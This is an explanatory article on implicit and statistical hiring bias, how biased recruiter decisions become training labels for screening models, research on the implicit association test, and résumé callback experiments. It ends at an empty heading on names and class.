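# Implicit Human Bias in Ratings and Hiring, and How It Enters Machine-Learning Training Data

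## How a human judgement becomes training data

Implicit bias is an automatic, unintentional and often unconscious tendency to judge members of a group differently. It matters for machine learning because companies train software on decisions that people have already made. Developers use large records of whom employers interviewed, whom managers promoted and what customers rated highly as examples of good judgement. If the people who made those decisions favoured some groups, a model trained on the records may repeat that bias, increase it, reduce it or even reverse it, depending on what the employer recorded and what the model has to predict.

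For example, a woman might apply for a job as an office administrator. Her résumé lists seven years of experience, a degree from a women's college, time as captain of a softball team and an eighteen-month gap between jobs. A recruiter with many résumés to read spends half a minute on hers and rejects it. The company's software adds her application to a table as a row. The last column shows whether the applicant got an interview, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so hers is 0. The other columns describe her résumé. Two years later the company decides to automate its screening, and a developer trains a model on this table.

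### Why the recruiter said no

The recruiter may have had a good reason, such as stronger competition that week. But the applicant's sex may also have counted against her, and could have done so in several ways.

The plainest source of bias is open prejudice, as when a recruiter thinks women should not have the job or does not want to work with them. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, meaning that an employer values two equally productive people differently because of who they are. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, traces the idea to Gary Becker's 1957 model, in which employers get some displeasure from each Black worker they hire. Kenneth Arrow objected that unprejudiced employers should make more money and eventually take over the market. Later models address this objection by taking into account that looking for work is slow. If some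 firms refuse to hire Black workers, those workers can expect less from continuing to search, so even an unprejudiced firm can offer them lower pay. An unprejudiced firm's pay records can therefore reflect the prejudice of its competitors.

A taste can also exclude people without being hostile. A recruiter may like people who went to the same college or played the same sport, and feel more comfortable with a new colleague who resembles the existing ones, so candidates who lack the resemblance lose the interview.

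Statistical discrimination requires no taste at all. Here an employer who cares only about productivity, and cannot observe it directly, uses averages for the applicant's group to guess at the individual. Edmund Phelps set out the standard version in 1972. The employer sees a noisy signal of each applicant's productivity (a test score, or the impression that a résumé leaves) and combines it with the group average:

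estimated productivity = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w equals V / (V + N), where V is the variance of true productivity within the group and N is the variance of the noise in the signal. The noisier the signal, the more the employer's estimate depends on the group average. If one group has a lower average, applicants from different groups with the same test score get different estimates.

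The formula can also lead to different outcomes for equally able groups. Suppose productivity in each of two groups averages 50, with a variance of 100, but the employer knows the colleges and former employers of one group well and those of the other badly. Let the noise variance be 25 for the familiar group, so that w is 0.8, and 100 for the unfamiliar group, so that w is 0.5. A signal of 70 then becomes an estimate of 66 for a familiar applicant and 60 for an unfamiliar one. A signal of 30 becomes 34 and 40, so weak applicants from the unfamiliar group get higher estimates. The errors cancel across each group, leaving both with the same average estimate. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain therefore denied in 1977 that Phelps had described economic discrimination. But employers usually hire by a cutoff. If productivity and noise are normally distributed and the employer interviews only people with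 estimates above 60, about 13 per cent of the familiar group and 8 per cent of the unfamiliar group get an interview.

An employer's belief about a group can be wrong, and even a correct belief can do harm. Onuchic describes a model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury in which workers choose whether to invest in a skill that employers cannot see directly. If employers expect few members of a group to have the skill, they discount good signals from that group. Its members then have less reason to acquire the skill, so fewer do, and the expectation comes true.

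In these economic models, the employer knows that group membership affects the decision. Bertrand, Chugh and Mullainathan (2005), in *Implicit Discrimination*, proposed that employers may also discriminate without intending to or noticing. They expected this to happen when people are inattentive, short of time or preoccupied, and when the right answer is unclear. Résumé sorting fits this description because the recruiter has other work waiting, has no formula for deciding who is good enough, and produces a "yes" pile and a "no" pile with little comment on either. Bertrand and her colleagues offered this as a hypothesis about where to look, and said that implicit attitudes could not explain every form of discrimination.

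The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) describes Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers but distrusts feedback from female colleagues and hires men over equally qualified women. Psychologists disagree about whether Frank must be unaware of his bias for it to count as implicit. Some reserve the word "implicit" for influences that a person does not notice. Others apply it to whatever is detected by indirect measures, such as the implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair groups with words. The encyclopedia also reports that recent findings have challenged the view that people cannot report their implicit biases. Both uses of the word are compatible with a definition in which implicit bias must be automatic and is often, but need not be, outside a person's awareness.

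Implicit bias is not sharply distinct from statistical discrimination. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (2023) cites a psychological theory that evaluators sort people into categories so easily that they fall back on their existing beliefs about the category, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Like statistical discrimination, this is a guess based on group averages, but evaluators make it quickly and without deciding to.

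### What the table leaves out

The table records the decision but not the motive, so the last column has a 0 for the applicant whichever of these accounts is true. Frank would produce the same row as a recruiter who disapproves of working women, one who prefers the company of men, or one who has reasoned that people with career gaps leave sooner.

An analyst with many rows of data can sometimes infer the motive behind the judgements, but not reliably. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) considers data in which several institutions judge the same people, as graduate schools do with doctoral applicants. Its tests can give suggestive evidence of taste-based or statistical discrimination, but a discriminatory taste may not show up in the choices. Most employers have less evidence, since each usually judges an applicant once.

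Losing the recruiter's motive is a serious problem for anyone who wants to change the recruiter's behaviour. Bertrand and colleagues suggest giving screeners more time and specific criteria, which might help Frank but would do little about a recruiter who discriminates deliberately. The motive makes no difference to the developer's model, because the 0 is the only record of the judgement in its training data.

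### From the table to a score

The developer uses supervised learning, which means fitting a rule to examples that come with answers. The columns that describe the résumé are the features, and the last column is the label, the recorded answer that the model has to predict. The developer fits the model to one set of rows, called the training data, and holds back other rows to test the finished model.

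In a simple model every feature has a weight. To score an applicant, the software multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, roughly the estimated chance of an interview. Training is the search for good weights. The software starts with arbitrary ones, scores a row, compares the score with the label and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In logistic regression, a common method of this sort, the rule is:

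change in weight = step size × (label − score) × value of the feature

Suppose that partway through training the model gives the rejected applicant, whose label is 0, a score of 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on "women's college", which has the value 1 for her and 0 for most people, falls by 0.06. The weights on softball and on having a career gap fall by the same amount. The weight on experience also falls, but many other rows will raise it again, because experienced applicants mostly got interviews. If recruiters regularly turned down graduates of women's colleges whose résumés were otherwise good, nothing will raise the weight on the college again.

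A habit that many recruiters share does considerable harm to the model, while one recruiter's bad mood on a given day does little. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) makes the general point that random measurement errors average out with enough data, but errors that differ between groups remain.

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, often based on how many interviews the company can hold. Applicants who score below it do not advance.

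### Where the judgement gets in

Human judgement can enter such a table through the label, through the choice of who has a row at all, and through the features.

Developers tend to treat the label as the truth. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, warned the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, against doing so. They gave the example of an employer that has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A computer trained on that employer's records would learn to reject them too. Replacing "interviewed" with a label closer to merit does not solve the problem, because performance reviews contain managers' opinions. Sales figures look more objective, but customers may respond better to some salespeople than to others, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Introduction*,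 the opening chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Data have label bias when the recorded label differs from the quality it should measure, and differs more for one group than another.

Collecting more data of the same kind will not remove bias in human ratings. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses many women's smiles, and it improves after the engineer collects more pictures of women. The other has a model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, that rarely predicts that women are suitable. He collects ratings of many more women, but nothing changes because the new ratings come from the same source as the old ones.

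Ordinary testing will not expose the problem either. The held-out test data carries labels from the same recruiters, so a model that reproduces their preferences looks accurate, as Barocas (2019) observes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*. To correct the labels, the developer would have to know what an unbiased recruiter would have decided, or how a rejected applicant would have done in a workplace that treated her fairly. Where earlier discrimination was deliberate, Barocas and Selbst (2014) write in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that there is frequently "no obvious method to adjust historical data".

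The table also has no row for people who never applied, perhaps because recruiters did not visit their colleges. A table used to model job performance leaves out even more people, because the company can record performance only for those it hired, a problem known as selective labels. Barocas and Selbst describe a firm with a few excellent older employees whose credentials differ from those of its many excellent younger ones. A model fitted to the whole staff will mostly pick up what distinguishes good young employees.

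Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici that shows how a tiny initial preference can produce such a gap. A firm has one position and two workers of nearly equal promise, and it starts with the one it thinks is slightly better. In research, where most news about a worker is good news, the firm soon lowers its opinion of a worker who goes without a discovery and gives the other a turn. In jobs such as night guard or airline pilot, where most news is bad, the firm keeps the favoured worker until something goes wrong. If nothing does, it never learns anything about the other worker.

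People also produce the features. An interview score is the interviewer's judgement. A column for the prestige of the applicant's college reflects a view about which colleges matter. Barocas and Selbst note that employers put enormous weight on a college's reputation, although it may reveal little about job skills. Members of some groups graduate from prestigious colleges less often, so employers who rely on that column overlook more of the capable people in those groups.

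The company might delete the column for sex before training, but the training data would still include the women's college and the softball team. An input that indirectly reveals group membership is a proxy feature; *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) gives racialized first names and gender-stereotyped activities as examples. Some proxies are irrelevant to the job, and a developer can drop them without losing useful information. Others are informative. The age at which someone began programming correlates with gender, but it also indicates how much practice they have had. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that distance between home and work was among its best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance also gives some information about race, so Evolv left it out. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious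 rule for deciding when a feature is relevant enough to justify such a correlation.

### A gap between groups is not yet a bias

If the finished table shows that women got interviews less often than men, recruiter bias is only one possible cause. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a toy case in which a company predicts performance reviews from college grades and an interview score, without using group membership. The model still selects one group more often because past reviews of the other group were lower. Managers may have marked that group down, the workplace may have kept its members from doing their best, or they may have had worse schooling years before anyone hired them. There may also be a real difference between the groups in what the job needs. These causes can combine, and the company cannot tell from its data how much each contributes.

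Mitchell, Potash and Barocas distinguish the world as it should be, the world as it is, and the world according to the data, a scheme that Stoyanovich presents to students in *Responsible Data Science*. Past injustice explains the gap between the ideal world and the actual one, while unrepresentative samples and measurement errors explain the gap between the actual world and the data. A biased recruiter's label of 0 is a measurement error if 0 is supposed to mean "unsuitable". If the data accurately record that someone lacks a skill they never had the chance to learn, there is no such error, but a model that correctly predicts the lack of skill may still pass on an old disadvantage.

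In US employment law, adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The common test is whether that group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. The rates of 8 and 13 per cent in the Phelps example would fail this test, although the two groups were equally able and the employer had no preference between them. Failing the test may be enough to start a lawsuit but not to win one, since a court will also ask whether the employer could have justified or avoided the disparity.

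### Back into the table

Once the company uses the model, its scores influence new human judgements. A recruiter may read a résumé after seeing its score, or may open only the résumés at the top of the list. Often nobody reads the rest. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* studied the algorithms of one vendor, pymetrics, and notes that when the algorithms do not recommend an applicant, the employer is likely to reject that applicant without human review.

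Another graduate of a women's college now applies. She scores 0.41 against a threshold of 0.5, so the software rejects her and writes a 0 in the last column. When the developer retrains the model the following year, the training examples include her row, and nothing in the table distinguishes it from one that a recruiter filled in after reading the résumé. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes this kind of cycle, in which past bias passes into automated decisions and then into later ones, as a feedback loop.

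## What tests of implicit bias measure and predict

Hiring records do not show why a recruiter rejected someone, so psychologists have tried to measure bias in the recruiter instead. People asked about a prejudice may hide it or not know that they have it. The implicit association test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published in 1998, therefore times how fast people sort words and pictures rather than asking them about their views. By 2021 researchers had used it in more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles, but they still disagree about whether a person's score helps predict how that person will treat others.

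### Taking the test

In the race version, a person at a computer sees one item at a time, either the face of a Black or white person or a word such as "happiness" or "tragedy". They sort each item into its category as fast as possible by pressing a left or right key. The test has seven blocks.

| Block | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Black |
| 2 | Good | Bad |
| 3 and 4 | White or good | Black or bad |
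| 5 | Black | White |
| 6 and 7 | Black or good | White or bad |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice, and faces and words alternate in the other four. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Lane, Banaji and colleagues, 2007) recommends 20 trials in blocks 3 and 6 and 40 in blocks 4 and 7. The test is based on the assumption that sorting is easier when a person already associates the two categories that share a key. Someone who associates good things more strongly with white people than with Black people should therefore be faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7. The first pairing tends to interfere with the second, so researchers usually reverse the order for half the participants.

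To compute the score, D, the software deletes any response slower than ten seconds. It also drops anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 0.3 seconds, since such people are hitting keys without trying to be accurate. Then:

D = ½ × [(mean time in block 6 − mean time in block 3) / SD of blocks 3 and 6 + (mean time in block 7 − mean time in block 4) / SD of blocks 4 and 7]

SD is the standard deviation of all the person's response times in the two blocks together. Suppose someone averages 800 milliseconds in block 3 and 950 in block 6, then 700 in block 4 and 790 in block 7, with an SD of 300 for each pair of blocks. The two ratios are 0.5 and 0.3, and D, their average, is 0.4. Dividing by the SD helps keep people who are slow at everything from getting extreme scores.

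A score of 0.4 is close to average. Between 2000 and 2006, visitors to two public websites completed the race test more than 730,000 times, with an average D of 0.37. That average was 0.86 standard deviations from zero, on the side that favours white people. When visitors stated their preference directly, the average was only 0.36 standard deviations from neutral. The correlation between test scores and stated preferences was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For a test that paired men with careers and women with family, the corresponding correlation was 0.16.

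### What one score can tell an employer

An IAT score is always a comparison between two categories, and it depends on how the test labels them. Lane and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants sorted well-liked Black athletes and disliked white politicians. Participants favoured the athletes when sorting by occupation and the politicians when sorting by race.

Researchers also disagree about what a score of zero means. Hart Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the point of no preference is about half a standard deviation above zero. If so, the test overestimates the share of people with an implicit preference for white people by about 30 per cent. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) defend the usual reading in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*. Their evidence is a meta-analysis of 36 studies, in which sets of three IATs correlated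 in a pattern that should appear only if zero means no difference.

People often get a different IAT score when they retake the test on another day. Across 58 studies, the average correlation between a first and a second test was 0.50, so roughly half the variation in scores from a single test reflects something stable about the people who took it. An employer that screened its recruiters with a single IAT would therefore misjudge many of them, and Greenwald and colleagues say that one test is not reliable enough to diagnose an individual. They compare the IAT to a blood pressure reading, which researchers repeat and average. In one data set, the average of eight IATs taken over two years had a retest correlation of 0.89.

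Greenwald and his co-authors also warn that an indirect test can pick up conscious as well as unconscious thoughts, so a high score does not show that someone is unaware of a bias.

### Does the score predict behaviour?

Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in another paper titled *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, combined 122 research reports on subjects from race to consumer brands. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions. Self-reported attitudes had a higher average correlation, 0.361. But in studies of Black–white relations, the IAT had the higher correlation, at 0.236 compared with 0.117 for self-report. This result made the test look especially useful for studying discrimination.

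Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They sorted the outcomes of racial and ethnic studies into six kinds, such as body language, judgements of people and policy preferences. The IAT predicted every kind except brain activity poorly, and did no better than simple questions about attitudes. They also suspected that the 2009 comparison was too favourable to the IAT, because other reviews had found correlations of about 0.25 between stated prejudice and behaviour. Their own average correlation for the IAT in Black–white studies was 0.148.

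Much of the gap between 0.236 and 0.148 comes from which results each team counted. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) compared the two data sets in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*. The 2009 team counted only correlations that theory, or the original researchers, gave some reason to expect. Oswald's team counted any outcome that arguably measured discrimination, including 33 correlations between race IATs and how participants treated or judged white people alone. These averaged −0.02. Under the 2009 rules, the average in Oswald's data rose to 0.204. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek call both policies justifiable. For hiring, the broader one seems more relevant, since a recruiter can discriminate by being generous to white applicants or harsh to Black ones.

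The largest of these reviews, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), found a lower average correlation, about 0.10, across 217 reports with 36,071 participants. Two of the test's leading defenders, Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, were on the team. Results varied widely, and the team expected 90 per cent of true correlations in this field to fall between −0.14 and 0.32. Correlations averaged 0.37 in the few studies that combined several favourable features, such as a standard IAT, a close match between test and behaviour, and an outcome that compared two groups directly. They averaged 0.02 in studies that lacked these features. Most of the research was also weak, with a median sample of 40 people, too few to reliably detect a correlation below 0.43.

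A correlation of 0.10 means that test scores account for about 1 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Suppose that half of all recruiters have high scores and half of all recruiters discriminate. At that correlation, 55 per cent of the high scorers would discriminate, compared with 45 per cent of the low scorers, a difference too small for the test to identify which recruiters discriminate. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that small effects still matter when they affect many people, or the same person repeatedly.

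Sceptics accept that small effects can add up across many decisions, but not that the correlation between IAT scores and discrimination shows that implicit bias causes discrimination on a large scale. In their 2015 reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald's team observed that IAT scores explained at most a small fraction of discrimination in every meta-analysis, however the data were coded. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack adds on his blog, Replication Index, that small effects build up only if the associations behind the score actually drive the decisions, which a correlation cannot establish. The two camps are now close on the size of the average correlation.

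### Recruiters who took the test

Most of these studies took place in laboratories, mainly with undergraduates. Rooth (2010), in *Automatic associations and discrimination in hiring*, studied working recruiters in Sweden. In correspondence experiments, he sent employers fictitious applications from men with Arab-Muslim or Swedish names and recorded the callbacks. He then tested a sample of these recruiters with IATs that compared Arab-Muslim with Swedish men on liking and on productivity at work, and asked them directly about both. Recruiters whose implicit associations were one standard deviation more negative were five percentage points less likely to invite the Arab-Muslim applicant.

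This is better evidence than most laboratory work offers, because the recruiters made real decisions before they took any test. In Rooth's working paper, their answers to the direct questions correlated only weakly with their IAT scores. We would expect a weak correlation if the recruiters were unaware of their bias, but also if they knew they preferred Swedes and did not want to tell a researcher.

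Bertrand and colleagues proposed that haste and ambiguity allow implicit bias to affect résumé screening, and they tested this idea in a small pilot. They asked 115 people, mostly undergraduates, to choose the 15 best of 50 résumés for an administrative assistant job. Each résumé had a randomly assigned first name that sounded either white or African American. Participants then took several IATs and reported how rushed they had felt. Those who had felt rushed chose fewer résumés with African American names. Participants who more strongly associated Black people with low intelligence on the IAT also chose fewer, and this link was concentrated among those who had felt rushed. Participants' stated attitudes had no apparent relationship to their choices.

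However, the pilot found no discrimination on average, and the researchers did not assign the time pressure. People who feel rushed may differ from calmer people in other ways, so the experiment cannot show that haste caused the bias. The meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues also complicates the theory. If implicit bias acts mainly when people have little control over what they do, IAT scores should correlate best with behaviour that is hard to control, but they correlated about equally with behaviour of every kind. The correlation between stated attitudes and behaviour did vary, with a predicted value of 0.01 for behaviour that people could barely control and 0.16 for behaviour they controlled easily. Haste may therefore weaken the influence of a recruiter's stated attitudes without strengthening the influence of implicit associations.

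### Changing the score, and training

If the associations that the IAT measures cause discrimination, weakening them ought to reduce it. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants, most of which used the IAT. The procedures shifted scores, though usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Those that directly weakened an association reduced the implicit measure by 0.23 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.10. In a few studies that made people feel threatened, behaviour changed by 0.39 standard deviations while implicit measures hardly moved. Across all the studies, changes in scores did not account for changes in behaviour. The team warns that noisy measurement could have hidden a real connection, but the results still give little support to the idea that lowering IAT scores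 would reduce discrimination.

These findings bear on the implicit-bias training that many employers give their staff, although few of the studies resembled a workplace course. More than four-fifths of the samples consisted entirely of university students. Only 17 samples, or 3 per cent, went through an intensive programme of several sessions, and fewer than 7 per cent were in studies that followed people over time. Patrick Forscher told the University of Arkansas, in *Research Examines the Link Between Unconscious Bias and Behavior*, that people often assume the effects of training last, but "barely any of the studies" had checked. Employers have little reason, on this evidence, to expect that a single session will change whom their recruiters interview. There is much less evidence about long programmes, because researchers have seldom tested them.

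An employer that evaluates its own bias training can easily get a misleading result. Greenwald and colleagues note that people tend to score further from zero on their first IAT than on later ones. If staff take the test before and after the training, their average bias will probably appear to fall even if the training did nothing, so the employer needs a comparison group that takes both tests without the training. Looking at interview decisions would be better still.

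### If the sceptics are right

Even if IAT scores revealed almost nothing about who discriminates, the gaps in hiring would remain just as large. Correspondence experiments measure discrimination by comparing employers' replies to equivalent applications, which requires no theory of the recruiter's mind. The biased decisions would still be in company records, and developers would still train models on them. Unconscious bias would become one hypothesis about why recruiters made those decisions, competing with open prejudice, a preference for similar people and deliberate guesses based on group averages.

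The hypothesis has some support. In a video game designed by Joshua Correll and colleagues, players decided not to shoot more quickly when an unarmed man was white than when he was Black, and the size of this difference was unrelated to their explicit prejudice. The results for Rooth's recruiters and the rushed students also fit the hypothesis. But most of this support rests on a mismatch between what people say and what they do, which dishonest answers or badly written questions would also produce. Automatic bias also doesn't always run in the expected direction. Replication Index's *Anti-Black Bias on the IAT predicts Pro-Black Bias in Behavior* (2019) re-examined two articles by Jordan Axt and colleagues in which participants unintentionally favoured Black candidates when deciding whom to accept or reject.

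A more direct test would vary how easily employers notice an applicant's group. Bertrand and colleagues described such a field experiment, then under way in India, where applicants often put their father's name at the bottom of the résumé. Some people there have a caste-neutral name but a father whose name reveals a lower caste. An employer who deliberately avoids lower castes has a reason to look for the father's name, but an automatic reaction should be weaker when the name is easy to miss. If only applicants whose own names reveal a lower caste received fewer callbacks, that would suggest that inattentive reactions play a part. The evidence would come from employers' replies, without an IAT.

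## Callback experiments with names on résumés

When a company's records show fewer interviews for Black applicants than for white ones, the cause may be bias or some other difference between the applicants. A correspondence experiment avoids this problem by using invented applicants. Researchers write résumés, put a randomly chosen name on each, send them to employers with real vacancies and count the callbacks.

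Researchers assign the names at random. The same résumé may go to one employer from Emily Walsh and to another from Lakisha Washington, and over thousands of applications both kinds of name appear on equally good résumés. If the callback rates then differ by more than chance would explain, employers must be responding to the names, though callbacks cannot show whether they do so knowingly.

Researchers in the United States had more often sent pairs of trained testers, one white and one from a minority, to apply in person. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), point out that two testers are never identical. Testers also know the study's purpose and may act in ways that produce the result they expect.

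### Boston and Chicago

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They adapted real résumés from job websites, using Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston, and substituted local schools and employers. To find names that signal race, they searched Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Jerome, which is distinctively African American in the records but which many people did not recognise as such.

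Most advertisements received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, with a Black-sounding name on one of each. The researchers sent 4,870 in all.

| Résumés | Callbacks, white-sounding names | Callbacks, Black-sounding names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% | 1.50 |
| Chicago | 8.06% | 5.40% | 1.49 |
| Boston | 11.63% | 7.76% | 1.50 |
| Women, administrative jobs | 10.46% | 6.55% | 1.60 |
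| Women, sales jobs | 8.37% | 6.83% | 1.22 |
| Men | 8.87% | 5.83% | 1.52 |
| Weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% | 1.37 |
| Stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% | 1.61 |

Applicants with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than applicants with Black-sounding names, about one for every 10 résumés sent compared with one for every 15. An extra year of experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so a white-sounding name helped about as much as eight more years of experience.

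Callback rates for individual names ranged from 2.2 per cent for Aisha to 15.9 per cent for Brad. These figures are rough, since each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. Chance could explain the variation within every group of names except the Black women's.

The discrimination was visible only in the combined replies to many advertisements. In 83 per cent of cases the employer called nobody, and in another 5 per cent it called equal numbers of white and Black applicants. About 8.4 per cent of employers favoured the white applicants and 3.5 per cent the Black applicants.

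Better credentials seemed to help Black applicants less than white applicants. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for white-sounding names and by 0.51 points for Black-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that training programmes alone might not close the callback gap, and that Black workers might have less reason to acquire skills. But the evidence that credentials helped Black applicants less is weaker than the evidence for the callback gap itself. The two gains differ by 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.6, so chance could easily explain the difference. When the researchers instead sorted résumés by how many callbacks their contents predicted, better résumés clearly helped Black applicants, though still less than white applicants.

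Bertrand and Mullainathan thought the usual economic theories fitted their results badly. The gap was similar across occupations, although jobs differ in how much customer contact they involve and how easily employers can check skills. Employers that advertised themselves as equal opportunity discriminated no less than others. Recruiters with many résumés to read may stop reading one when they see a Black-sounding name. That would explain why the gap was steady and why credentials helped applicants with those names less, if the benefit really was smaller.

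### Large companies

The Boston and Chicago experiment sent at most four résumés per advertisement, too few to identify which employers discriminated. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters designed a much larger experiment to identify them. They chose 108 large companies and aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each, every job in a different county. They planned to send eight applications for each job, in pairs with one white-sounding and one Black-sounding name. Between October 2019 and April 2021, with a break early in the pandemic, they sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs.

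Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with white-sounding names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. This gap of 2.1 percentage points means that applicants with white-sounding names were 9 per cent more likely to be contacted.

This is far smaller than the 50 per cent in Boston and Chicago, and much of the difference comes from the large companies' higher callback rates. They contacted about three times as large a share of their applicants, and the same gap in percentage points is a smaller fraction of a higher rate. The gap in the first experiment was 3.2 points. At that experiment's callback rates, a gap of 2.1 points would have been about 33 per cent.

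In Boston and Chicago, the callback rate for Black-sounding names was 67 per cent of the rate for white-sounding names, which would fail the four-fifths test of adverse impact. At the large companies it was 92 per cent, which would pass. However, US law also forbids an employer to treat an individual applicant worse because of race, and a company that passes the test can still do that.

The average also conceals large differences between companies. Some of these are luck, because 108 companies would get different estimates even if they all behaved identically. Kline and colleagues therefore subtracted the variation that luck should produce:

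variance of true gaps ≈ variance of estimated gaps − average squared standard error

The remaining standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected only about one of these to be a false alarm. They found no evidence that any company favoured Black-sounding names.

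Men and women got almost exactly the same contact rate on average because companies that favoured men offset companies that favoured women. The gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies.

Companies that made their callbacks from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps. Central control of recruitment may therefore reduce discrimination, although these companies could also differ in other ways. The gaps were similar whichever outside vendor's software ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms caused the differences between companies.

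Newer data may help explain why some organisations discriminate more than others. *Hiring Discrimination in the Organisational Context* surveyed 2,506 recruiters in Germany, Norway, Poland and Romania in 2024 and 2025. The recruiters judged invented candidates, who differed in nationality, gender and care obligations, and described their own organisations. They knew they were answering a survey, so their answers cannot replace callback data.

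### Grading the companies

Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, named the companies and graded 97 of them. Ranking the companies by their estimated gaps would have produced many mistakes, because the estimates were noisy. They gave a wrong ordering of two companies four times the weight of a correct one. If p is the probability of ordering a pair correctly, the expected benefit of ranking that pair is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Companies that they could not order with that much confidence would ideally share a grade.

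The method sorted companies into three grades. On average, companies with the worst grade contacted applicants with white-sounding names 24 per cent more often than those with Black-sounding names, and companies with the best grade did so 3 per cent more often. The researchers expected only 3.9 per cent of pairs of companies to be in the wrong order, but keeping errors this rare left the grades with little detail. Only two companies got the worst grade, and the grades captured about a quarter of the variation between companies.

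Adding information about each company's industry raised that share to 70 per cent and the number of companies with the worst grade to nine. Racial discrimination was highest in the industries that sell cars and car parts, which include AutoNation and Napa Auto Parts, and in other retail, which includes CVS, according to BFI's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a summary from an economics institute at the University of Chicago. Kline and colleagues say their estimates are not a legal finding against any company.

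### Trends, countries and gender

*Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring* (2017), by Lincoln Quillian, Devah Pager and colleagues, pooled 24 US experiments conducted since 1989 to look for changes over time. White applicants received 36 per cent more callbacks than African Americans and 24 per cent more than Latinos. The gap for African Americans had not changed in 25 years, but there was modest evidence that the gap for Latinos had narrowed. *Do black lives matter to employers?*, a later experiment in Boston and Philadelphia, used applicants with experience in policing, firefighting or code enforcement. Before the killing of George Floyd in 2020, 24.5 per cent of white applicants and 17.9 per cent of Black applicants got a reply, which made the rate for white applicants 37 per cent higher.

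Quillian and Lee (2022), in *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities*, extended the comparison to 90 studies, with about 174,000 applications, in Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. For each study they divided the majority group's callback rate by the minority group's. Across all six countries this ratio rose by about 0.01 per cent a year, which is almost no change.

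The exceptions included France, where discrimination fell, and the Netherlands, where it seems to have risen. Even in France, white applicants still got 50 to 70 per cent more callbacks than Black, Middle Eastern and North African applicants after 2010. Across the six countries, the ratio of white applicants' callback rate to that of Middle Eastern and North African applicants was about 40 per cent higher in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Quillian and Lee attribute this mainly to the reaction to terrorist attacks and the wars that followed. The evidence for individual countries can be thin; Germany, for example, had only six studies.

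Countries also differ in how much their employers discriminate. *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* draws on 97 experiments in nine countries. White natives received nearly twice as many callbacks as nonwhite applicants in the countries with the most discrimination, but only about 25 per cent more in those with the least. France had the most discrimination, followed by Sweden.

The direction of gender bias depends on the job. *On the Trajectory of Discrimination* (Michael Schaerer and colleagues, 2023) pooled 85 field experiments from 1976 to 2020, with more than 360,000 applications. Employers used to favour men for jobs associated with men and for mixed jobs, but after 2009 this preference disappeared and may have slightly reversed. For jobs associated with women, employers discriminated against men throughout the period. When asked to predict the results, both scientists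 and members of the public expected more bias against women than the experiments found.

*The “Big Two” in Hiring Discrimination* notes that correspondence experiments have been better at detecting discrimination than at finding its causes. Stereotypes are probably one cause. *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates* (Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues, 2024) compared the results of North American experiments with how warm and competent people think different groups are, and found that these perceptions helped predict who got callbacks.

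### Do names signal class instead of race?

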